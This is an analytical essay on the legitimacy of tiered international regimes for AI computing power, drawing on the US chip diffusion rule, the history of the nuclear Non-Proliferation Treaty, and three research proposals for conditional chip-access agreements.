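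A country that objects to a chip limit can complain in many forums, none of which has the authority to change the limit. International organisations launched 166 initiatives to govern AI between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities, but none of these organisations became the central regulator.

A defender might reply that the restricted states need not actually agree, as long as they would agree if they reasoned well. Scharpf traces this idea to Immanuel Kant, for whom a law is justified if everyone it affects could rationally accept it. He also repeats the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that such a test can justify very intrusive government, particularly when independent experts decide what is rational. In a compute regime, those experts might all come from the privileged states.

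These objections do not give every restricted state a right to block every limit. Results can excuse more exclusion when the danger is urgent and nearly everyone recognises it, as with keeping the means to make a biological weapon from terrorists. When a limit lasts for decades and affects which countries can build an AI industry, governments disagree about the aim itself, so results excuse less exclusion.

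### Six tests for a tiered regime

These theories overlap enough to yield a short list of tests:

- Voice: the restricted states take part in making and revising the rules, including the definition of success.
- Stated reasons: the regime publishes its reasons for each important restriction, and critics can answer them.
- Public criteria: a government can find out in advance what puts a country in each tier, and the regime applies the same criteria to friends and rivals.
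- Appeal: a country can ask someone other than the original decision-maker to review its placement, and the reviewer can change it.
- Delivered benefits: the restricted states actually receive the safety, technology or money that the regime promises.
- Comparison with feasible alternatives: no workable regime would achieve similar safety with less exclusion.

A regime has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the tests it passes and the more fully it passes them. Buchanan and Keohane treat their three substantive criteria in the same way. But if Schmidt is right, a regime that fails both the voice and benefits tests is illegitimate even if it states its reasons, makes its criteria public and allows appeals. The minimal moral standard also still applies, since no amount of consultation would excuse serious human rights violations.

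### Applying the tests to the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule, which would have put most of the world under national chip quotas, does badly on most of these tests. Its defenders could object that the tests don't apply, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote about international institutions and the Bureau of Industry and Security is a national agency. They could also argue that a country doesn't rule its customers by declining to sell them its own products.

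This is a good objection to applying the tests to an ordinary export ban. It is less convincing here because the rule looks much more like governing other countries. A Taiwanese manufacturer would have needed American permission to supply a Malaysian buyer, even if both their governments approved of the sale. The rule also limited where companies from the eighteen partner countries could build data centres if they used its broadest approval.

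The rule fails on voice. It was an interim final rule, a form that lets an agency impose binding requirements before considering comments, and no other government had to approve it. Chipmakers lobbied against it and the European Commission objected, so outsiders had some power, but lobbying favours those who already have influence in Washington. The middle group also included democracies such as India and Poland, whose continuing consent Buchanan and Keohane would normally require.

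The Bureau did better at giving reasons. It published its general case for limiting chips and for trusting its eighteen partners. But it did not explain why it placed individual countries in the middle tier, or why it put Haiti in the same tier as China.

The criteria were only partly public. Any government could look up its tier and calculate its exact quota, but it could not work out what would move it to a better tier. Membership of export-control arrangements had not been enough for Austria or Greece, and the Bureau's criterion of shared security interests left so much to American judgement that a government could hardly plan to meet it.

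A government in the middle group could negotiate for a larger quota by offering assurances, but it could not ask an independent reviewer to correct a mistake. Washington, which had set the quota, would also decide whether to raise it.

Nobody can measure the rule's benefits, because the United States never enforced it. As written, it would have given the restricted countries some protection from AI misuse and let companies that accepted strict security conditions obtain large allocations. But Poland and Malaysia had faced no limit before, so the quotas were a loss for them. By design, even approved companies from the middle group would have stayed about a year behind the leading developers.

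The comparison with alternatives is harder to settle. The American draft of early 2026 would have scaled requirements to the size of an order, mostly without country tiers, and the November rule extended licensing to only five more countries. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), a student essay from Georgetown University, proposes easier access for any partner that meets security and governance requirements, along with funding to build data centres. Masoud warns that countries without access to American technology will buy from other suppliers, and recalls that Britain restricted the emigration of skilled engineers but still failed to keep its steam technology to itself. The analogy is loose, because emigrating engineers could take their knowledge with them, which isn't possible with a chip factory.

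The World Internet Conference goes further and claims that technology controls have not effectively limited the spread of AI. But the diffusion rule's quotas never took effect, so this claim cannot apply to them. A defender of the rule could still argue that smugglers would respond to a list of five countries by moving to a sixth, and that only a worldwide cap would prevent this. If so, the rule might pass this test despite its breadth. But its defenders would have to show that the extra security was worth restricting more than a hundred countries, and that a worldwide licence requirement without unequal quotas would not have provided it.

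## What did the nuclear treaty's unequal bargain offer, and did it hold?

Other governments had no vote on the diffusion rule, but almost all of them chose to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which also puts countries in unequal classes. Diplomats negotiated it in the 1960s, when President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and scholars disagree about how much the treaty did to keep the number that low. Its members also disagree about whether the two classes of countries kept their promises to each other.

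### What the articles require

The treaty has eleven articles. The table lists the main duties of each class of state, based on the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states to acquire them | Must not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
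| III | No inspections required | Must accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy; duty to share equipment and knowledge | Same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Same |
| VIII | Each can block an amendment | Can block one only while on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

Under Article IX, the nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested one only in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The members could amend the date, but any of the five could veto the change.

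Article I bars the five nuclear states from handing nuclear weapons to anyone, including each other. It bars other kinds of help only when the recipient is a non-nuclear state, so the United States could go on helping Britain design its weapons. Neither Article I nor Article II limits how many weapons the five may build.

The IAEA carries out the inspections required by Article III, known as safeguards. A non-nuclear state must negotiate an agreement with the agency that enters into force within 18 months of the start of talks. The agreement covers all peaceful nuclear material under the state's control, wherever it is. The five nuclear states have no such duty, although each later voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. Members of both classes may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards.

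In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Members must also facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, with particular attention to developing countries. But the article doesn't create a fund or require any country to supply any particular item. It doesn't mention uranium enrichment, which can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. Members have argued ever since about whether the right includes enrichment, and some have proposed guaranteed fuel supplies so that fewer countries would want their own enrichment plants.

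Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so Article V also promised non-nuclear states access to such explosions at a low price that excluded the cost of research. No international service to provide them ever operated.

Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament, although only the five nuclear-armed members have weapons to give up. The article sets no deadline or target number of weapons, and it assigns nobody to check progress. Non-nuclear states therefore have precise duties that inspectors can verify, while the main duty of the five is to negotiate.

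Two provisions in Article X limited how long a state would have to accept the unequal terms. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

### Why most states joined

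Many governments probably joined mainly for assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. Two rivals that could each build a bomb might both prefer that neither did, but neither would dare to abstain without knowing that the other had abstained too. The treaty gives each a binding promise from the other and inspectors to check it. Countries such as West Germany and Japan also had American protection, so they gave up less by renouncing weapons of their own.

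When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, four states opposed it (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA's record. Thirteen of the abstaining states were African. Argentina, Brazil and India also abstained, as did France, although the treaty would recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. India is the only one of these 25 states that has never joined the treaty.

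The usual account is that non-nuclear states joined the treaty as part of a grand bargain, renouncing the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. A rival account is that the treaty was a cartel of the two superpowers, which wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb and bribed or threatened some of their clients into signing.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that neither account works without the other. In their game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how states respond to each other's choices, most states will give up nuclear weapons if others do the same, but a few want the bomb whatever the others do. If those few succeed, their neighbours have reason to reconsider. Somebody must therefore coerce the few, which is feasible only if most states comply voluntarily. The superpowers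 also have to act together. If only one of them put pressure on an ally, for example, the other could win that ally over by being more lenient.

According to this theory, the superpowers began to collude because allies with new nuclear weapons had become harder to manage, as France had within NATO and China had in its relations with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman document this collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and test the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

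Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) collects four scholars' reviews of Coe and Vaynman's article and related work. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that French and Chinese disobedience explains the change in policy. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about Germany, and that Washington changed course once Soviet missiles could reach American cities and it had to stabilise the arms race. In *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Nye dates superpower cooperation on nonproliferation to the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s, before either France or China had the bomb. But Nuti points out that the United States was still sharing some of its nuclear arsenal with NATO allies at the end of that decade. These objections are about why the superpowers colluded, and they do little to weaken Coe and Vaynman's evidence that they did.

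Enforcement was uneven. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller studied American policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. Washington tried to stop all three from building nuclear weapons and, when it failed, pressed them to keep the weapons secret and untested. Julia Macdonald, who reviews their work in the same forum, thinks this shows that Washington tried harder than critics had assumed, but she suspects that it would have imposed heavier sanctions on less valuable partners. In Pakistan's case, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington would set its objection aside "for the time being".

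Broken promises would threaten the treaty if it is a bargain, and a quarrel between the great powers would threaten it if it is a cartel. If Coe and Vaynman are right, both matter, because resentful members cost more to police. Macdonald asks what would happen if the United States no longer wanted to pay for enforcement, and whether China would help. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a cartel to regulate transfers, more countries start selling nuclear technology and compete for buyers. She adds that the conditions that let Washington and Moscow prevent this may be disappearing. A 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, urges the United States, Russia and China to revive their cooperation. It openly states that the system has protected the superpowers' dominance for decades, and treats this as a reason for them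 to preserve the system.

### The argument over inequality

The political scientist Joseph Nye gave the best-known defence of the two classes in a 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He had helped to develop President Carter's non-proliferation policy, as he recalls in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), so he was hardly a neutral observer. He defends the inequality by its consequences, arguing that if many states had nuclear weapons, nearly everyone would be in more danger, including the states that had wanted equality.

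Nye returned to this reasoning after Russia invaded Ukraine, in *Will the Ukraine War Fuel Nuclear Proliferation* (Nye, 2022). He argues that each new nuclear power increases the chance of accidental use, makes crises harder to manage and complicates later attempts at control. New arsenals may be especially dangerous because a country that has just acquired one and its neighbours pass through what he calls a "valley of vulnerability". He concludes that all countries gain more in the long run from a strong regime than from arsenals of their own.

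Ukraine is also the hardest case for this view. It gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory under a 1994 agreement in which Russia, Britain and the United States offered assurances about its borders. Russia, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye calls it too simple to assume that the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe. But even if countries would be safer on average in a world with few nuclear powers, a particular country may be worse off without a bomb, and its government has to decide based on that country's own situation.

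Jaswant Singh, then senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to the Indian prime minister, set out the government's case for India's five nuclear tests of May 1998 in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He starts from the principle that all nations' security interests are equally legitimate. He asks why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they make the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence would not work in South Asia if it works in the West.

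Singh also explains why India refused to join. India called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965. By then it had fought a war with China, in 1962, and China had tested a bomb. India sought international security guarantees and found none, so in 1968 it decided not to sign. Because it had never joined, it broke no treaty obligation when it tested nuclear weapons. Singh complains that China, which had joined, helped Pakistan's weapons programme and suffered no penalty.

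Singh adds that the treaty's two classes hide a third, made up of non-nuclear members such as Japan, South Korea and most of NATO that rely on American weapons for protection. He argues that only Africa and southern Asia are outside any such arrangement, and he calls these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He oversimplifies by counting all of Latin America as under American protection, although the region has its own treaty banning nuclear weapons. Still, he is right that a country sacrifices less by giving up the bomb if an ally will use one on its behalf.

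Indian critics of the tests rejected the argument at the time. Himal's *India doomsday clock* claims that India was militarily safer in early 1998 than it had been ten years before, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. It also points out that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Pakistan carried out its own tests within weeks, as Nye's reasoning would predict. Singh demands either disarmament or equal security for all, but he ends by declaring India a nuclear-weapon state, which gave India equality with the five without changing the position of most other countries.

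Nye and Singh were partly answering different questions, since Nye asked whether a world with few nuclear powers is safer, while Singh asked which states should have to go without nuclear weapons. The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald connects the two questions in "Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2013). She treats fairness as necessary for the regime to work, because states that think it unfair have less reason to support it. In her view, the regime's fairness depends heavily on whether the nuclear-weapon states keep their side of the bargain, especially on disarmament. So inequality that non-nuclear states could accept on the way to disarmament becomes much harder to justify if it is permanent.

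### Members, outsiders and one departure

The treaty has 191 members, counting North Korea. France and China joined only in 1992. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined as a non-nuclear state in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, have never joined, and neither has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. The other members have never agreed on whether it left lawfully, which is why lists of members differ. Its case exposed a weakness in Article X, the withdrawal clause, since a country can acquire nuclear technology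 as a member and then leave before it builds a weapon.

### The permanent extension of 1995

The members met in New York in 1995 to decide how long the treaty should last. They agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. A series of fixed terms would have given the non-nuclear states repeated chances to demand progress on disarmament.

*A subtle call to greatness*, an article about American foreign policy after the Cold War, argues that the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to make the treaty permanent. The two superpowers together had been unable to do this during the Cold War. The extension was formally unconditional, but it came with political commitments, including regular reviews and a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests. America's Best History, a website that reprints the extension decision, notes that the conference also adopted a resolution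 for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

Singh thought the treaty's indefinite extension legitimised the five arsenals for ever. He wrote that India could otherwise have kept its nuclear option open without openly building weapons. He overstates the legal effect, because the extension also prolonged the duty to negotiate disarmament. But the non-nuclear states did lose their power to let the treaty expire, and the commitments they received in exchange have had limited results. The test ban opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons.

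### Review conferences and the 2017 ban

The members hold a conference to review the treaty about every five years. They adopt final documents by consensus, so a single government can block a text that nearly all the others support. Only four of the eleven conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, adopted a final document reviewing how the treaty had worked.

Two of those documents contained substantial promises. Williams (2024) explains in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* that the members agreed in 2000 on a moratorium on tests, irreversible reductions in weapons and talks to stop the production of bomb material. The 2010 document had a 64-point action plan, which included reducing the role of nuclear weapons. States now disagree about whether these promises are legally binding. NATO's leaders declared in 2023 that the alliance's nuclear forces are the "supreme guarantee"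 of its security, which is hard to reconcile with giving them a smaller role.

Many non-nuclear states lost patience and negotiated a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It bans the weapons for every member, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Williams reports that its supporters see it as filling a legal gap, because biological and chemical weapons were already illegal for everyone. They also wanted to condemn a system in which a few countries keep a monopoly. Most supporters have stayed in the older treaty as well, so they object to how the five recognized nuclear powers have behaved under it, not to its ban on new ones.

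The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without agreement, the third failure in a row. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states had spent four weeks negotiating, and the final draft was eight pages long. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put it forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. Diplomats told the Association that the United States insisted on keeping a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the paragraph and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

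Accounts of the 2026 failure differ in emphasis. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional dispute and finds the same pattern in the failures of 2015, when the United States blocked a text over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and 2022, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the 2026 failure to differing views on disarmament. Viet called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" but said that other sections had also caused difficulty.

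Negotiators had also weakened the draft before it failed. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had removed all expressions of concern about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February 2026. Adopting the draft would therefore have settled little between the two classes. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use.

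### Did civilian help restrain weapons programmes?

Under the grand bargain, countries give up the bomb and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. But the same help makes a bomb easier to build. A research reactor can produce plutonium, and the scientists who run it learn skills that a weapons programme needs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

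The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in "Spreading Temptation" (2009). He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and compared them with countries' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists.

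In "Talking Peace, Making Weapons" (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's aid to its members, the kind of aid closest to what Article IV promises. They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle (turning uranium into fuel and handling it after use) from the agency's other work, much of it in medicine and farming. Countries that received fuel-cycle projects were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

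Both studies are observational, and a government that already wants a bomb may ask for civilian help as a first step, in which case its ambition partly explains the help. The number of agreements is also a poor measure of how much technology a country received. Most countries that receive help never try to build a weapon, so the risk can be small even if it is higher among them.

Nicholas Miller reaches a more reassuring conclusion in "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017), though he studied nuclear power programmes rather than foreign assistance. These programmes provide relevant skills, but he argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give suppliers something to cut off. The three studies are compatible if the effect depends on what the supplier provides and how much the recipient then relies on it. Radiotherapy equipment is a fairly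 safe reward for restraint, while a fuel-cycle laboratory is much riskier. This complicates the bargain, because the help countries most value for technological independence is often the help that brings them closest to a bomb.

### Which promises were kept

The non-nuclear states have mostly kept their promise. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons at some point, but besides the five nuclear states the treaty recognises, only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea now have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never accepted the ban. A few members, including Iraq and Libya, broke it by running secret programmes, but neither of those two built a bomb.

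The promise of peaceful technology was partly kept. Many members have received reactors, training and medical equipment, and the IAEA still runs an aid programme. But after India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to restrain sales of the most sensitive technology even to treaty members under inspection. Developing countries complained that a group they did not belong to was narrowing their rights under Article IV. The suppliers could answer that those rights depended on not building weapons, but they weakened this case when they later exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from their usual conditions.

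Disarmament is the promise that non-nuclear states most often say the five have broken. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, to 12,241 in January 2025, according to a count cited by Geo News. Most of the reduction came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow, which still own about 90% of the total. But the reduction falls short of disarmament. Some nuclear-armed states are now enlarging their arsenals, and no treaty limits the two largest now that New START has ended.

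The International Court of Justice unanimously advised in 1996 that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. On that reading, more than half a century of unfinished negotiation is hard to defend. The five nuclear-weapon states can reply that Article VI sets no deadline and that disarmament depends on their security, so the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has breached the article.

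Some non-nuclear states also expected that accepting inspections would make them safer. The treaty never guaranteed this, and the attacks on Iran's inspected facilities have made it harder to believe. At the 2026 conference, Iran and some other states stressed that two nuclear-armed countries, the United States and Israel, had attacked a non-nuclear member's inspected facilities, and they called this a violation of international law. Iran's critics answer that the IAEA's board had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

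## What tiered agreements on AI computing power have been proposed?

Under three plans published in 2023 and 2024, only states that regulate their AI industries to an agreed standard would get chips or trade. The plans concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A state could earn its place by meeting the standard, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves its privileged class for countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967. All three plans come from researchers, not from governments in negotiation.

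### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of the chip supply chain to promote peaceful uses of AI while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, named the plan after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower committed the United States to doing the same for nuclear technology. Members of the agreement would make three commitments.

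Each member would commit to holding frontier systems on its territory to common safety standards. These standards would be deliberately limited to preventing global catastrophes, such as those caused by a biological weapon made with a model's help or by an autonomous system that people cannot control. Developers or regulators would test a model for specific dangerous capabilities before its release. Clear rules would determine whether and how a developer could release a model that had any of these capabilities, and each country could treat other models as it liked. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

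The commitment to benefit sharing would require the states that gain most from AI to fund programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. O'Keefe sees this partly as compensation for the costs of regulation, and he wants the recipients to help shape the whole agreement from the beginning. He also warns that a state might accept shared chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, as North Korea showed when it withdrew.

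The last commitment, non-proliferation, puts excluded countries at a disadvantage. Members would stop outsiders from developing or obtaining high-risk systems by protecting model weights from theft and restricting chip exports. They might later restrict exports of cloud computing and the weights themselves. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to look at first like COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. He adds that members may want procedures to keep the most powerful among them from acting alone.

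O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Under this proposal, member states would instead negotiate standards, a central organisation would publish them, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members or evaluate their rules, and members would review one another. The most influential members would also use their own intelligence services, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct violations. A state that kept breaking the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

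### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the export controls that the United States and its allies already operate. He would turn them into an incentive for good regulation. His model is Article III of the nuclear treaty, under which members may export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only if inspectors safeguard it. His Secure Chips Agreement would work like this:

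1. A government adopts rules for frontier AI. They apply to training runs above a threshold of about 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A company planning such a run has to notify the government, protect the model from theft, and submit the result to safety tests. Later it might also need approval before it starts.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, develops common safeguards for these national systems. It monitors whether countries and their companies comply.
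3. If the agency certifies a country's system, buyers there may import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.
4. Members of the agreement do not supply large quantities to countries that fall short. If one of these countries later complies, the members reassess it.

Belfield argues that refusing to sell a country the best chips would hurt it because each generation is soon out of date, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying and can't rely on a stockpile. He would leave small purchases and ordinary chips mostly alone, and estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of even high-end chip production. He argues that the agreement could work with only five producers as founders: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

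The conditional access would come last, however. Producers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. They would then make each chip's current holder responsible for it and audit suppliers at random. Next they would require security features in the hardware. One could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal, and another could slow or stop a chip that lacked a renewed authorisation. In the final phase, compliance with the agency's safeguards would determine who may buy chips. Producers would therefore tighten their control well before other countries could qualify for access. They would not have to offer that access at all, since Belfield describes the earlier phases as preserving an option.

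### Certifying a country's regulation

The oldest plan, from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), relies less on chips than the others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or projects. The idea comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The American aviation regulator runs its own assessments against the same standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight is inadequate. The international body sets the standards but leaves punishment to countries whose markets others want to enter.

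An AI organisation of this kind would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. For example, Trager and colleagues suggest that governments license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

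Member states would then refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Unlike an export ban, the import ban could put pressure on a country that makes its own chips, but it would be harder to enforce because software crosses borders more easily than hardware.

In the stronger version of the plan, a country has to enact these trade restrictions to get its certificate. Treaties often fail because each member hopes that another will punish violators. Under this plan, the punishment would already be in every member's law, and governments would have to act to stop it. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could break down.

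Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would save them the cost of a technical agency. Leading states would oversee their own companies, partly because foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets. The plan does not cover AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

### How the plans compare

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification |
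|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts in the privileged class | The United States and its democratic allies | The five chip-producing countries, probably with other American allies | A founding group, perhaps only a few major players |
| Condition of entry | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits and keep risky systems from non-members | Regulate frontier AI to the agency's standard and track advanced chips | Adopt the standards and be able to enforce them; possibly also restrict trade with uncertified countries |
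| Who judges | The central organisation, other members, and the leading members' own agencies | The International AI Agency; members reassess countries that have failed | The International AI Organization |
| What members receive | Chips, software and a share of AI's benefits | Permission to buy advanced chips in large quantities | Access to members' markets, and eligibility for chips without a guarantee |
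| Do leading states accept inspection? | In principle, by experts and other members | In principle; remote monitoring comes first and site inspections are a distant goal | Auditors examine their regulators, but not their companies unless they agree |

The nuclear treaty requires no inspections of its five nuclear-weapon states, so on paper all three plans require more of the leading states. The difference may be smaller in practice, because O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient towards their own leading AI companies and that it may be harder to make governments regulate systems they build themselves. If governments end up holding the most dangerous systems, inspectors who see only commercial projects will miss them. Later objections to the nuclear comparison are partly based on this problem.

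### The case for a conduct test

The proposers' best argument for a conduct test is that a country can change its laws but not its past. India's past kept it from joining the nuclear treaty as a recognised nuclear power, however responsibly it behaved. Austria and Greece could not tell what would get them into the top tier of the American diffusion rule. Under a conduct test, a government that wants more chips can look up what it has to do.

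The diffusion rule would have put Brazil, for example, under a national quota. Under Belfield's agreement, Brazil could pass a frontier AI law, join the chip registry and let the agency monitor its largest data centres. A Dutch data centre would have to meet the same requirements. Much of the law would place little burden on the many countries with no company capable of a frontier training run.

Poor countries might lack the staff to meet even a fair standard, but a case from aviation shows that a country can fail a conduct test and then get help to pass it. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and other countries donated courses. The aviation organisation later announced that Kyrgyzstan had resolved the problem. AI regulation may be harder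 to teach, since far fewer people know how to do it.

Supporters of a club also argue that it would be easier to start. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list the difficulty of persuading states to participate among the main obstacles to any international regulator. A club avoids part of that difficulty because it can begin with willing states. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the certification plan, argue that a few major players could set the standards, and that their trade rules would then give other states a reason to join. The possibility of a small club might even make a broad agreement easier, because states that hold out for better terms would risk exclusion.

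Belfield also argues from fairness. Suppose the producing countries require expensive safety measures from their own companies, while another country advertises that it has no such rules, which Belfield compares to being a tax haven. On this view, that country is seeking special treatment, and the producers would have little reason to supply it with chips that it used to undercut their companies and endanger their citizens.

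He also insists that critics should compare his agreement with existing export controls, not with free trade in chips. When he wrote, China faced a near-total ban on advanced AI chips, and his agreement would at least have offered a way out of it. The contrast is weaker now that American officials review some sales to China case by case. The argument also works only for countries that already face restrictions. Poland and Kenya need no American licence to import chips today, so for them a Secure Chips Agreement would be a new condition rather than a concession, though they might accept it for the sake of safety.

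### Is the condition open to everyone?

Rules that are formally open to all can still favour the countries that wrote them. The founders of these clubs would draft the standards before most other countries had joined, and those with advanced AI companies would know far more about the technology. That knowledge would matter when revising a compute threshold, which needs regular updates as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. Trager and colleagues expect leading states to withhold some of the technical knowledge behind such decisions. They suggest that the organisation could sometimes consider a standard even if the state recommending it doesn't explain why it is necessary. If it were adopted, restricted states would have to meet a requirement without being able to examine the reasons for it, which is a serious defect if legitimacy depends on stated reasons.

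To give outsiders a voice, the certification plan includes board seats for states without advanced AI industries. It also suggests reserving seats for whichever states are most advanced at the time, similar to what the IAEA does for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. These reserved seats would at least change hands as countries developed, unlike the veto over amendments that the nuclear treaty gives its five nuclear-weapon states. Trager and colleagues openly accept some loss of equity to keep powerful states in.

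Joining would also be harder for some countries than for others, depending on their foreign ties. Members of Chips for Peace would have to help keep risky systems and the chips behind them from non-members, and the stronger certification plan requires participants to ban imports that contain uncertified AI. If China stayed outside, Japan would mostly be formalising the export controls it already has on chip-making equipment, while Malaysia or Brazil, which both trade heavily with China, might have to give up Chinese products and suppliers. Eligibility would then depend on a country's alignment as well as its conduct, since a country that regulated its own AI perfectly could still fail to qualify because it would not take sides.

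China is the hardest case. Suppose it adopted every safeguard and admitted monitors:

- Under Chips for Peace, it might still not qualify, because O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join. He does accept that the agreement would be much weaker without China if China managed to build an independent chip industry.
- Belfield's rules would entitle it to chips, but he expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. Nobody would then be in a position to certify it.
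- The certification plan could give it a certificate and access to members' markets. But Trager and colleagues note that a certificate would probably be necessary for chip exports, not sufficient, because governments consider other factors too.

None of the plans would guarantee China chips in return for good conduct. This may be a reasonable security policy, since a government that regulates commercial AI well can still use chips for its armed forces. But it means that access would not depend only on conditions any country can meet, and a Chinese official would have good reason to point this out.

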